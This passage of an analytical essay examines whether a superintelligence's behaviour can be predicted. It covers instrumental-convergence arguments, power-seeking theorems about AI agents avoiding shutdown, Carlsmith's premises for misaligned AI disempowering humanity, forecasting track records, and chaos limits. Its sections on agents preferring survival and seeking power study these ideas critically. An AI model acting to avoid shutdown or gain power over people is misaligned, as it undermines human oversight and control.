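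Sequences of decisions produce larger biases. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes, one a day, and may keep only one. If her desires are random, the first prize has a 1 in 10 chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she will wait. The same reasoning favours keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose *a* or *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Two of the three possible results require her to keep her desires, so if she is equally likely to favour each result, there is a two in three chance that she keeps them.

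But a preference for having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires favour the roulette, because it can lead to more choices. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but does not show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

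A random agent is as likely to choose the Macarena as the power station partly because no later choices follow. Power is useful mainly for what an agent can do later, so a one-off choice leaves out most of its value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) focuses on those later choices. It describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, because the agent can do no worse there and may do better.

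Survival fits this pattern if an agent that stays alive can do nothing and so get the same lottery as if it were dead. Gallow would not accept that the lotteries are the same, because in his model being idle and being dead are different outcomes, and Sia could prefer either. The disagreement is partly about whether a random agent cares only about final results or also about how they come about.

Tarsney accepts that convergence often predicts nothing, because many positions do not rank clearly by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The better position depends on what the agent is like:

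| Agent's goals | Chance of a good outcome if it eliminates one | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good, one is bad | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is good, nine are bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily satisfied agent wants the first position and a demanding agent wants the second, so a forecaster cannot predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

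Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, avoids this problem because every agent would find it at least as good as anything else. Convergence is therefore most informative about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, and least informative about one among strong rivals. One agent can have absolute power without taking power from others. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza that another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

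### Counting goals and training systems

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems on power-seeking, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward in each and discounts later rewards by a factor γ at every step. They define the power of a state *s* as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where *V(s)* is the most total reward the agent can obtain starting from *s*, *R(s)* is the reward for *s* itself, and *E* averages over the rewards the agent might have. A state has a lot of power if the agent could do well from there under many different rewards.

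The paper then considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Under most reassignments, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer. Shutdown leaves an agent no further options, so avoiding it is usually best. For example, suppose a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled at random, being switched off gets the highest reward only 1% of the time.

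Thorstad objects that power in this sense only means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, and an agent's goal might be, for example, to save the whales. He also proposes a simple fix, in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so engineers could make them harmless. If a clever agent would avoid Dreamland because it is much the same as being switched off, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

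His deeper objection is that agents do not get their values by shuffling. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding crimes to the list increases the number of shuffled values that favour crime, but it does not make a decent person more likely to commit one. How an agent acts depends on the values that its upbringing, or a machine's training, tends to produce.

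This seems right, but it means Thorstad's optimism also depends on how training works. He cites the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act when its actions had real consequences. Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence thesis, also thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train out unwanted tendencies.

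### Chess and Go engines as a guide

Board games are the clearest case of machines outperforming people, so they are a small test of how strange superior play looks. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess in less than a day by playing itself, without studying any human games. It beat the chess program Stockfish, though it lost 24 games in one set of 1,200.

Much of its play was familiar. It rediscovered openings people had used for centuries, and experts could see the point of most of its moves. Researchers who examined its network found quantities that human players also use, such as the balance of material, and many they could not interpret. A forecaster in 1900 could have guessed that a superhuman chess player would fight for the centre and protect its king.

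People had anticipated less in Go, even though they knew all the rules and had studied the game for more than two thousand years. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, some professional commentators at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Go engines also invade corners much earlier than teachers used to recommend, and professionals now copy them.

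From tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, the best play becomes more surprising as the games get more complex. Three games are not enough to establish a rule, but the world is more complex than Go, so the pattern is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence's methods would look familiar. Unlike the world, though, the games had fixed rules, a known goal and equal starting positions, and the programs could easily practise millions of times. Skill also does not make up for every handicap. A grandmaster with plenty of time should usually beat a chess engine that starts without its queen.

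Work on real software falls between a board game and the open world. Genewein and colleagues list, among other recent results, an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could give users powers they should not have. Security engineers already knew this kind of flaw and could have predicted that more existed, but not where. In a field that people understand well, they may be able to foresee the kinds of things a superintelligence will find, but not the specific findings.

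### Easy calls and stacked assumptions

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some end states are easy to predict even when the path is not. In thermodynamics, for example, nobody can follow every molecule in an ice cube, but anyone can predict that it will melt in hot water. Yudkowsky wrote with similar confidence in 2023, in a passage that Gallow quotes, that if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone's death would be "the obvious thing that would happen".

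We can predict that heated ice will melt because heat shuffles its molecules, and almost all the arrangements they can reach are liquid. The equivalent claim about AI would be that almost all goals lead to disaster for people. Even if that is true, training does not choose goals at random, so predicting disaster also requires evidence that training will miss the few safe goals. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that it will, but the comparison with ice does not show this.

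The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the classic case against such speculation in *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He described arguments in which "if" introduces a merely possible technology and "then" introduces a consequence that seems to demand attention now. He argued that this makes the possibility look like a fact, and that the imagined future distracts people from present problems.

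Arguments about superintelligence often contain several ifs. Thorstad sets out one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
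5. This will grow until humanity loses all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A person can find each of the six premises likely and still think the conclusion unlikely. If each premise has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each has a probability of 0.7, it is about 12%.

This multiplication does not settle the dispute in Nordmann's favour. The result covers only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. A 12% chance of losing everything also deserves attention now, even though it is too low to predict catastrophe with confidence. Confident forecasts of a good outcome also rest on assumptions, such as that developers will notice bad goals in time and be able to correct them. Nordmann's criticism is strongest against people who stop mentioning their assumptions. Carlsmith lists his premises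 separately, so readers can see which ones they doubt. Critics of instrumental convergence mostly doubt the third and fourth, which depend on how developers train their systems.

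## How far ahead people have forecast successfully

Few people have made precise forecasts decades ahead and had them checked. The best test so far began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started asking specialists in world politics how likely certain events were over the next 25 years. The last of these 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

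### A test that took 25 years

Sceptics about long-range forecasting think that small accidents soon make history unpredictable. More hopeful researchers expect some subjects, though not all, to stay predictable for decades. Tetlock and his colleagues wanted to find out whether forecasters could succeed on at least one subject, so they chose two that change slowly: which countries have nuclear weapons, and where national borders lie.

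The researchers wanted questions harder than whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb, but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years. They compare the task to an engineer's, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can use the slope, the soil and the foundations to estimate how fast the risk grows.

Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven such specialists and nine specialists in secession, civil war or border disputes. In each year, participants estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change.

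India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to test bombs and declare themselves nuclear powers. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows show the score of someone who gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which such a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

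| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the other participants. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the ones that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also had a lower rate of false alarms. Of the events they gave a probability above 50%, 23% didn't happen, compared with 45% for the others.

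Specialists had no advantage on borders, although both groups beat the base rate. Errors on borders also grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists know much less about what moves a border. They think a forecaster could do well on the nuclear questions by asking whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or outsiders could force it to stop. In 1997, one specialist expected North Korea to need another five to ten years to build a bomb, and it tested one nine years later.

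The researchers list many weaknesses in their study, including small samples and a crude measure of expertise. Participants had about a minute for each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so they rounded many small risks down, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also accept the sceptics' complaint that they picked favourable questions in a calm period of history. The nuclear result is based on only three countries, though the specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the difficult cases.

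In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A good record in quiet years is therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee a rare catastrophe.

### How small yearly chances add up

Long-range forecasts also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. Suppose an event has the same probability *f* in every period, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

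1 − (1 − f)^T

because (1 − f)^T is the chance that it never happens. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, and the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Someone who adds up the yearly risks gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%.

The participants' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, and the nuclear specialists' were closest. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If the risk stays constant, for example, a 20% chance of an event in the next five years implies a 67% chance in the next 25.

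The risk often changes over time, and for a developing technology it almost certainly will, because the chance that someone builds a given machine next year depends on how far engineers have got by then. The formula is still useful for checking whether a forecaster's short-range and long-range answers are consistent.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Old forecasts of technology would be a closer comparison for AI than forecasts of borders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed past exercises in forecasting ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. People tend to list old predictions that support their view of long-range forecasting, whether those are successes or famous failures. Open Philanthropy looked for whole collections of forecasts instead, but most had problems that made them impossible to score fairly.

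The most basic problem was vagueness. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check (the real figure was about 370). But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to check, because it's unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that does well on IQ tests and can do nothing else.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources gave no count for that exact year, and it isn't obvious where a city ends. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a bad one if they were 90% sure. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so an impressive record might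 only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

Forecasters have a better record over shorter periods. Tetlock also helped run the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose questions mostly looked one to six months ahead. Its most accurate participants were called superforecasters. On a rough measure of whether they leaned towards the right answer, they did about as well a year before a question closed as four months before. A year ahead, ordinary participants did no better than chance. Open Philanthropy thinks this is compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy fairly slowly over longer periods, but the tournament did not test that.

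### Forecasts of AI

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Language models surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters in 2022 and 2023, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the journalist Kelsey Piper helped draft. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

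A smaller miss followed in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

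In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000.

The first claim came on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. One of the company's internal systems produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that the result needed further scrutiny.

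A second claim has stronger outside confirmation. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations specialising in computer-checked mathematics certified the next day that both the proof and the formal statement of the problem are correct.

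They had to check the statement separately because Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement its author wrote, which might not match the real problem. The certification covers this check, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* claimed that nobody outside the team had reported doing it. Alpöge also posted a new Navier–Stokes paper with Tristan Buckmaster on 20 November. Nobody outside their team had checked that paper when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

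The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication in a journal and at least two years of scrutiny (Dagens PS, *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*). But it now looks very likely that AI at least helped to solve a Millennium problem in 2026. If that counts as a yes, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.90, worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%.

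Whether the Riemann hypothesis proof counts depends on how the question is worded. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he does not fully understand. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the proof would not count. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

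In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) used a looser test. They asked 339 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and the median answer was 60%. The Riemann proof seems to pass that test already. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, so a solution in 2026 would have seemed unlikely to the median expert, but far from impossible.

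### Were the forecasters wrong or unlucky?

A list of surprises is the kind of evidence Open Philanthropy warned about, because people remember dramatic misses. Forecasters do better in more systematic checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found only one large underestimate among the benchmarks it covered. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey in which experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions about right overall.

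Some forecasters have overestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. When the group later graded its early predictions, it found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

Astral Codex Ten also reports a defence of forecasters who expected too little AI progress. Even well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 5% chance, and progress in one area of AI tends to come with progress in others. The misses might therefore be one mistake that shows up in many questions.

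Whether the predicted events were independent makes a big difference to how bad a forecasting record looks. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and all ten happen. If the milestones were independent, the chance of this would be one in ten billion, and the forecaster would clearly have been wrong. But if all ten depended on whether a single technique worked, and that technique had a 10% chance of working, they would all happen one time in ten, so an observer could not conclude much from the result.

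The defence works well for misses that happen at the same time, but less well for misses spread over several years. Language models surprised people in 2022, and forecasters then had four years to raise their estimates before they gave a Millennium problem a 5% chance of being solved. Alternatively, their usual method may suit AI badly. Superforecasters typically start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. In AI, people may do better by reasoning from a big theory, such as that more computing power reliably produces more capable models. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. If forecasters who have raised their estimates keep being surprised in the same direction, bad luck will become a much less plausible explanation.

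### When do forecasters expect general AI?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

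The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, someone who held both of the median expert's views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by then (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

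In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the arrival of an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. An automated coder could arrive long before a system that beats lawyers, accountants and teachers at their jobs, so someone could expect the first early and the second late.

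The groups would still disagree if they all used the same definition. Asked when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037.

None of these dates is a forecast of superintelligence, which is a higher bar than AGI.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

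The nuclear specialists could study countries that had already built bombs, and others that had tried and given up. Nobody can study past superintelligences. Laplace proposed a rule for such cases: if something has had *n* chances to happen and never has, the probability that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). Applied year after year, the rule gives a probability of

25/(n + 26)

that it happens at least once in the next 25 years. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, *n* is 70 and the answer is 26%. If it starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, *n* is 14 and the answer is 62.5%. Both starting points are reasonable, and there are no past cases that could show which is better. The rule also ignores everything people know about how AI is progressing.

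Forecasters of superintelligence get almost no feedback, unlike weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. Tetlock and colleagues call poor feedback the deepest shortcoming of their study. For example, there was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, but the true risk could have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one, so forecasters who thought the risk was high or negligible can all say that history was consistent with their view.

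People can get some feedback by forecasting smaller steps in AI. Good forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are some evidence of skill at predicting when a superintelligence will arrive, if it comes from the same trends, but much weaker evidence of skill at predicting what would happen afterwards. Forecasters in the 25-year study succeeded on slow changes with known causes, but the study suggests that the best of them may be especially vulnerable to a sudden change in how often things happen. Many people expect a superintelligence to cause that kind of change.

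The questions may also stop making sense. Open Philanthropy notes that long-range forecasts often concern technologies or measures that nobody has properly defined yet, and that governments may stop collecting the figures needed to check the forecasts. One solution is to have people judge the result later, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology.

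That solution also requires judges who still understand the question. In 1997 a forecaster could ask whether Pakistan would test a nuclear bomb by 2022 and safely assume that "Pakistan" and "nuclear bomb" would still mean the same things then. Someone who asks today what the unemployment rate will be 25 years after a superintelligence arrives has to assume that people will still have jobs.

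## Chaos and missing information

Some long-range forecasts fail because forecasters reason badly or get too little practice, and a superintelligence might do better. Others fail because the system is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting point soon lead to very different results. A chaotic system can follow strict laws with no randomness, but nobody can forecast it in detail for long, because nobody knows its starting point exactly.

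### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon of a system is how far ahead a forecast of it stays better than its long-run average. Suppose a predictor measures the starting state with a small error *d*, and the error grows exponentially at a rate *L*. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *D*, the horizon is

T = (1/L) ln(D/d)

If errors double every day, *L* is ln 2, or about 0.69 a day. A predictor that can tolerate an error 1,000 times larger than the one it started with can forecast about 10 days ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Instruments a million times more precise would add only about 20 days. To forecast a year ahead, the predictor would need a starting error about 10¹¹⁰ times smaller than the error it can tolerate, a ratio far larger than the width of the observable universe measured in atoms, which is about 10³⁷.

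A cleverer predictor can reduce *d* by building better instruments, and it can avoid errors from bad theories or sloppy calculation. But thinking harder does not change *L*, which is a property of the system.

The formula is a simplification, because errors in real systems grow faster at some times than at others.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon of an idealised pinball machine. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of *G* = 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

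To see how errors grow, follow two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance *db* apart:

1. A ball whose path would pass a distance *b* from the centre of a disk hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
2. The two balls therefore hit at slightly different angles. The difference is dθ = db/(R cos θ).
3. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so their directions now differ by 2dθ.
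4. They travel at least a distance *G* to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2G dθ apart.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least 2G/R, which is 5 for this machine. After *N* bounces it has grown at least 5^N times. Heninger starts with an error about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres:

| Bounces | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
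| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 11 | 5 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit the middle of the disk, the other would miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for 12 bounces, however good its simulation.

Some of Heninger's simplifications favour the predictor, such as the assumption that it knows the ball's speed and direction exactly. His starting error is more doubtful. He says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, but *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) puts the quantum uncertainty for a billiard ball at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two million times smaller. With that starting error, the pinball would stay predictable for about 21 bounces. An atom's width may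 still be a fair practical limit, since the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of jostling atoms. The choice between the two figures hardly matters, because the smaller one adds only nine bounces.

Albrecht and Phillips estimate that quantum uncertainty makes a game of billiards unpredictable after about 8 collisions. They assume the balls travel a metre between collisions, so each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. Air becomes unpredictable in less than one collision, because by the time a nitrogen molecule reaches its next collision, the uncertainty in its path is about 18 times its radius. A molecule of air, which Laplace compared to a planet, is therefore a poor example of a predictable object.

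They even suggest that an ordinary coin toss is a quantum event. The timing of nerve signals in the hand varies by about a thousandth of a second, enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn, and they trace this variation to random molecular motion. They offer this only as a plausibility argument, but if it is right, no predictor could call the toss a minute beforehand. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that once the coin is in the air, a robot with a high-speed camera could predict how it will land.

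Other commenters accepted Heninger's calculation but argued that it doesn't limit how well anyone can play, because skilled players steer the ball away from the chaotic parts of the machine.

### Weather

Weather is the chaotic system people have the most practice forecasting. Heninger and Johnson put the useful limit of weather simulations at about 10 days, after which the historical average for the place is a better forecast. Shorter forecasts have improved roughly linearly. Heninger and Johnson suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day has become exponentially harder to forecast, as the horizon formula implies.

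According to that formula, a predictor could still see as far ahead as it liked, given good enough instruments, because every halving of the starting error adds the same amount of time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be worse than this. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so an error in a tiny swirl soon spreads to slightly larger ones, and then more slowly to larger ones still. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, two days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, one day for the step before that, and so on. However small the error is at first, it reaches the largest systems within

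4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 8 days

These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Better instruments remove only the smallest and fastest steps, so the horizon never exceeds eight days, even as the starting error shrinks towards zero.

Textbooks often put the real limit on weather forecasting at about two weeks. People usually credit that figure to Lorenz, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Jule Charney and colleagues, and disputes the figure itself. The researchers used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from records of past weather. For past dates, they adjusted the starting state of the atmosphere to reduce the forecast's error, then ran the model forward. These hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that has already happened, stayed skilful for at least 33 days.

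This suggests that much of the difficulty of forecasting beyond two weeks comes from not knowing the starting state well enough. But nobody has yet made such a forecast in advance. The researchers could check each adjustment against weather that had already happened, which a real forecaster cannot do. GraphCast's starting state contains millions of numbers, so some adjustments may have compensated for faults in the model instead of correcting errors in the data.

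*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) used a small version of GraphCast with grid points one degree apart (about 110 km at the equator). This grid is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds, so the study limits its conclusions to large weather patterns. Lorenz's argument is about errors that begin at much smaller scales, which is another reason for caution.

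AI weather models also seem to get the growth of small errors wrong. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that give a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors well. The paper also cites Selz and Craig, who found that two earlier models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, missed this rapid growth when they started from slightly altered data.

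*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether such failings are "features or bugs" of accurate models. They may do little harm in everyday forecasting, since real measurements contain much larger errors. But they matter a great deal for finding the ultimate limit of prediction, because a model in which tiny errors grow too slowly will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is therefore less secure than it once seemed, but only skilful forecasts made a month in advance would show it is wrong.

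### Facts that have not arrived yet

Even a predictor with perfect instruments would lack some of the facts it needs. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael bases this claim on relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light.

Light from the sun takes a little over eight minutes to reach Earth. If a flare erupted on the sun one minute ago, it could disturb radio signals here in about seven minutes, but nobody on Earth can know about it yet. A warning from a probe near the sun would arrive no sooner than the flare's light.

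The same is true of any future event, however near. To be certain what will happen in this room tomorrow, a predictor would have to know about everything that could affect the room by then, which includes anything now within a light-day, or 26 billion kilometres. Light leaving the edge of that region now will not reach the room until tomorrow, so a predictor in the room cannot have all the information before the event happens.

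Ismael argues that the delay in learning about distant events is only part of the problem. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether a distant event comes before or after this moment, as long as light could not have travelled between the two. So there is no objective sense in which those events have already happened but are not yet known.

Even under Newton's physics, which sets no speed limit, a predictor inside the universe could not be certain of the future. Any list of past events, however long, fits more than one future, because an object not on the list could always pull things off course. To be certain, the predictor would have to know that the list was complete, and it could collect facts forever without learning that. Laplace avoided this problem by giving his intelligence knowledge of everything in nature. Ismael uses the result to explain why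 devices that defy predictions do not contradict determinism. The laws can still be deterministic, in the sense that the complete state of the universe at one time fixes all later states, even though no predictor inside the universe ever has the complete state.

This makes certainty impossible, but it does not show that forecasts must be poor. Astronomers can't rule out a dark object approaching the solar system at nearly the speed of light, but they still predict eclipses centuries ahead. The argument matters more in practice when the system is also chaotic, because a chaotic system can magnify even a very weak outside influence.

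### Can a system think its way to better predictions?

Most predictors run short of data long before they reach any limit set by the speed of light. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used this to argue against the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. He reasoned that prediction is an essential part of intelligence, so a system that cannot easily improve its predictions cannot easily become much more intelligent.

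He described an ideal predictor using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. P(H), the prior, is how likely the predictor thought the hypothesis was before it saw the data, and P(H|D) is how likely it should think it afterwards. Benthall listed four ways to make better predictions, and asked how far a system could get with each by rewriting itself:

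| What could improve | Limit on self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It cannot do better than a perfect calculation |
| Speed | It cannot run faster than its hardware allows |
| Prior | It has no intelligent way to choose a better one without data |
| Data | There is no fixed limit, but it must get the data from the world |

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 60% of the time, and it lands heads in six of ten tosses. Bayes' theorem gives a 55% chance that it is biased. A superintelligence that saw the same ten tosses and knew nothing else would have to give the same answer. If someone kept tossing the coin and got 60 heads in 100 tosses overall, a person with a calculator could work out that the chance had risen to 88%.

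Benthall also pointed out that if improvements get harder to find as a system becomes more intelligent, its progress could settle into a steady pace instead of accelerating. He admitted that his argument was not decisive and that the difficulty of getting better data depends on the system's surroundings. That is a large concession, because a real system might have access to the internet, laboratories and money. He concluded that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

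Real predictors are also far from using their data perfectly. Other astronomers had the same records as Halley, but he was the one who saw that three recorded comets were the same comet. The coin example doesn't require this kind of insight because it supplies the only two hypotheses worth considering, whereas much of the work in science is thinking of the right hypothesis.

### Are people close to the limits?

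Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, replied to several arguments of this kind. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, for example, had written that uncertainty builds up so quickly that beyond a certain time extra computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepted that prediction has limits, but answered that this does not show that people are anywhere near them.

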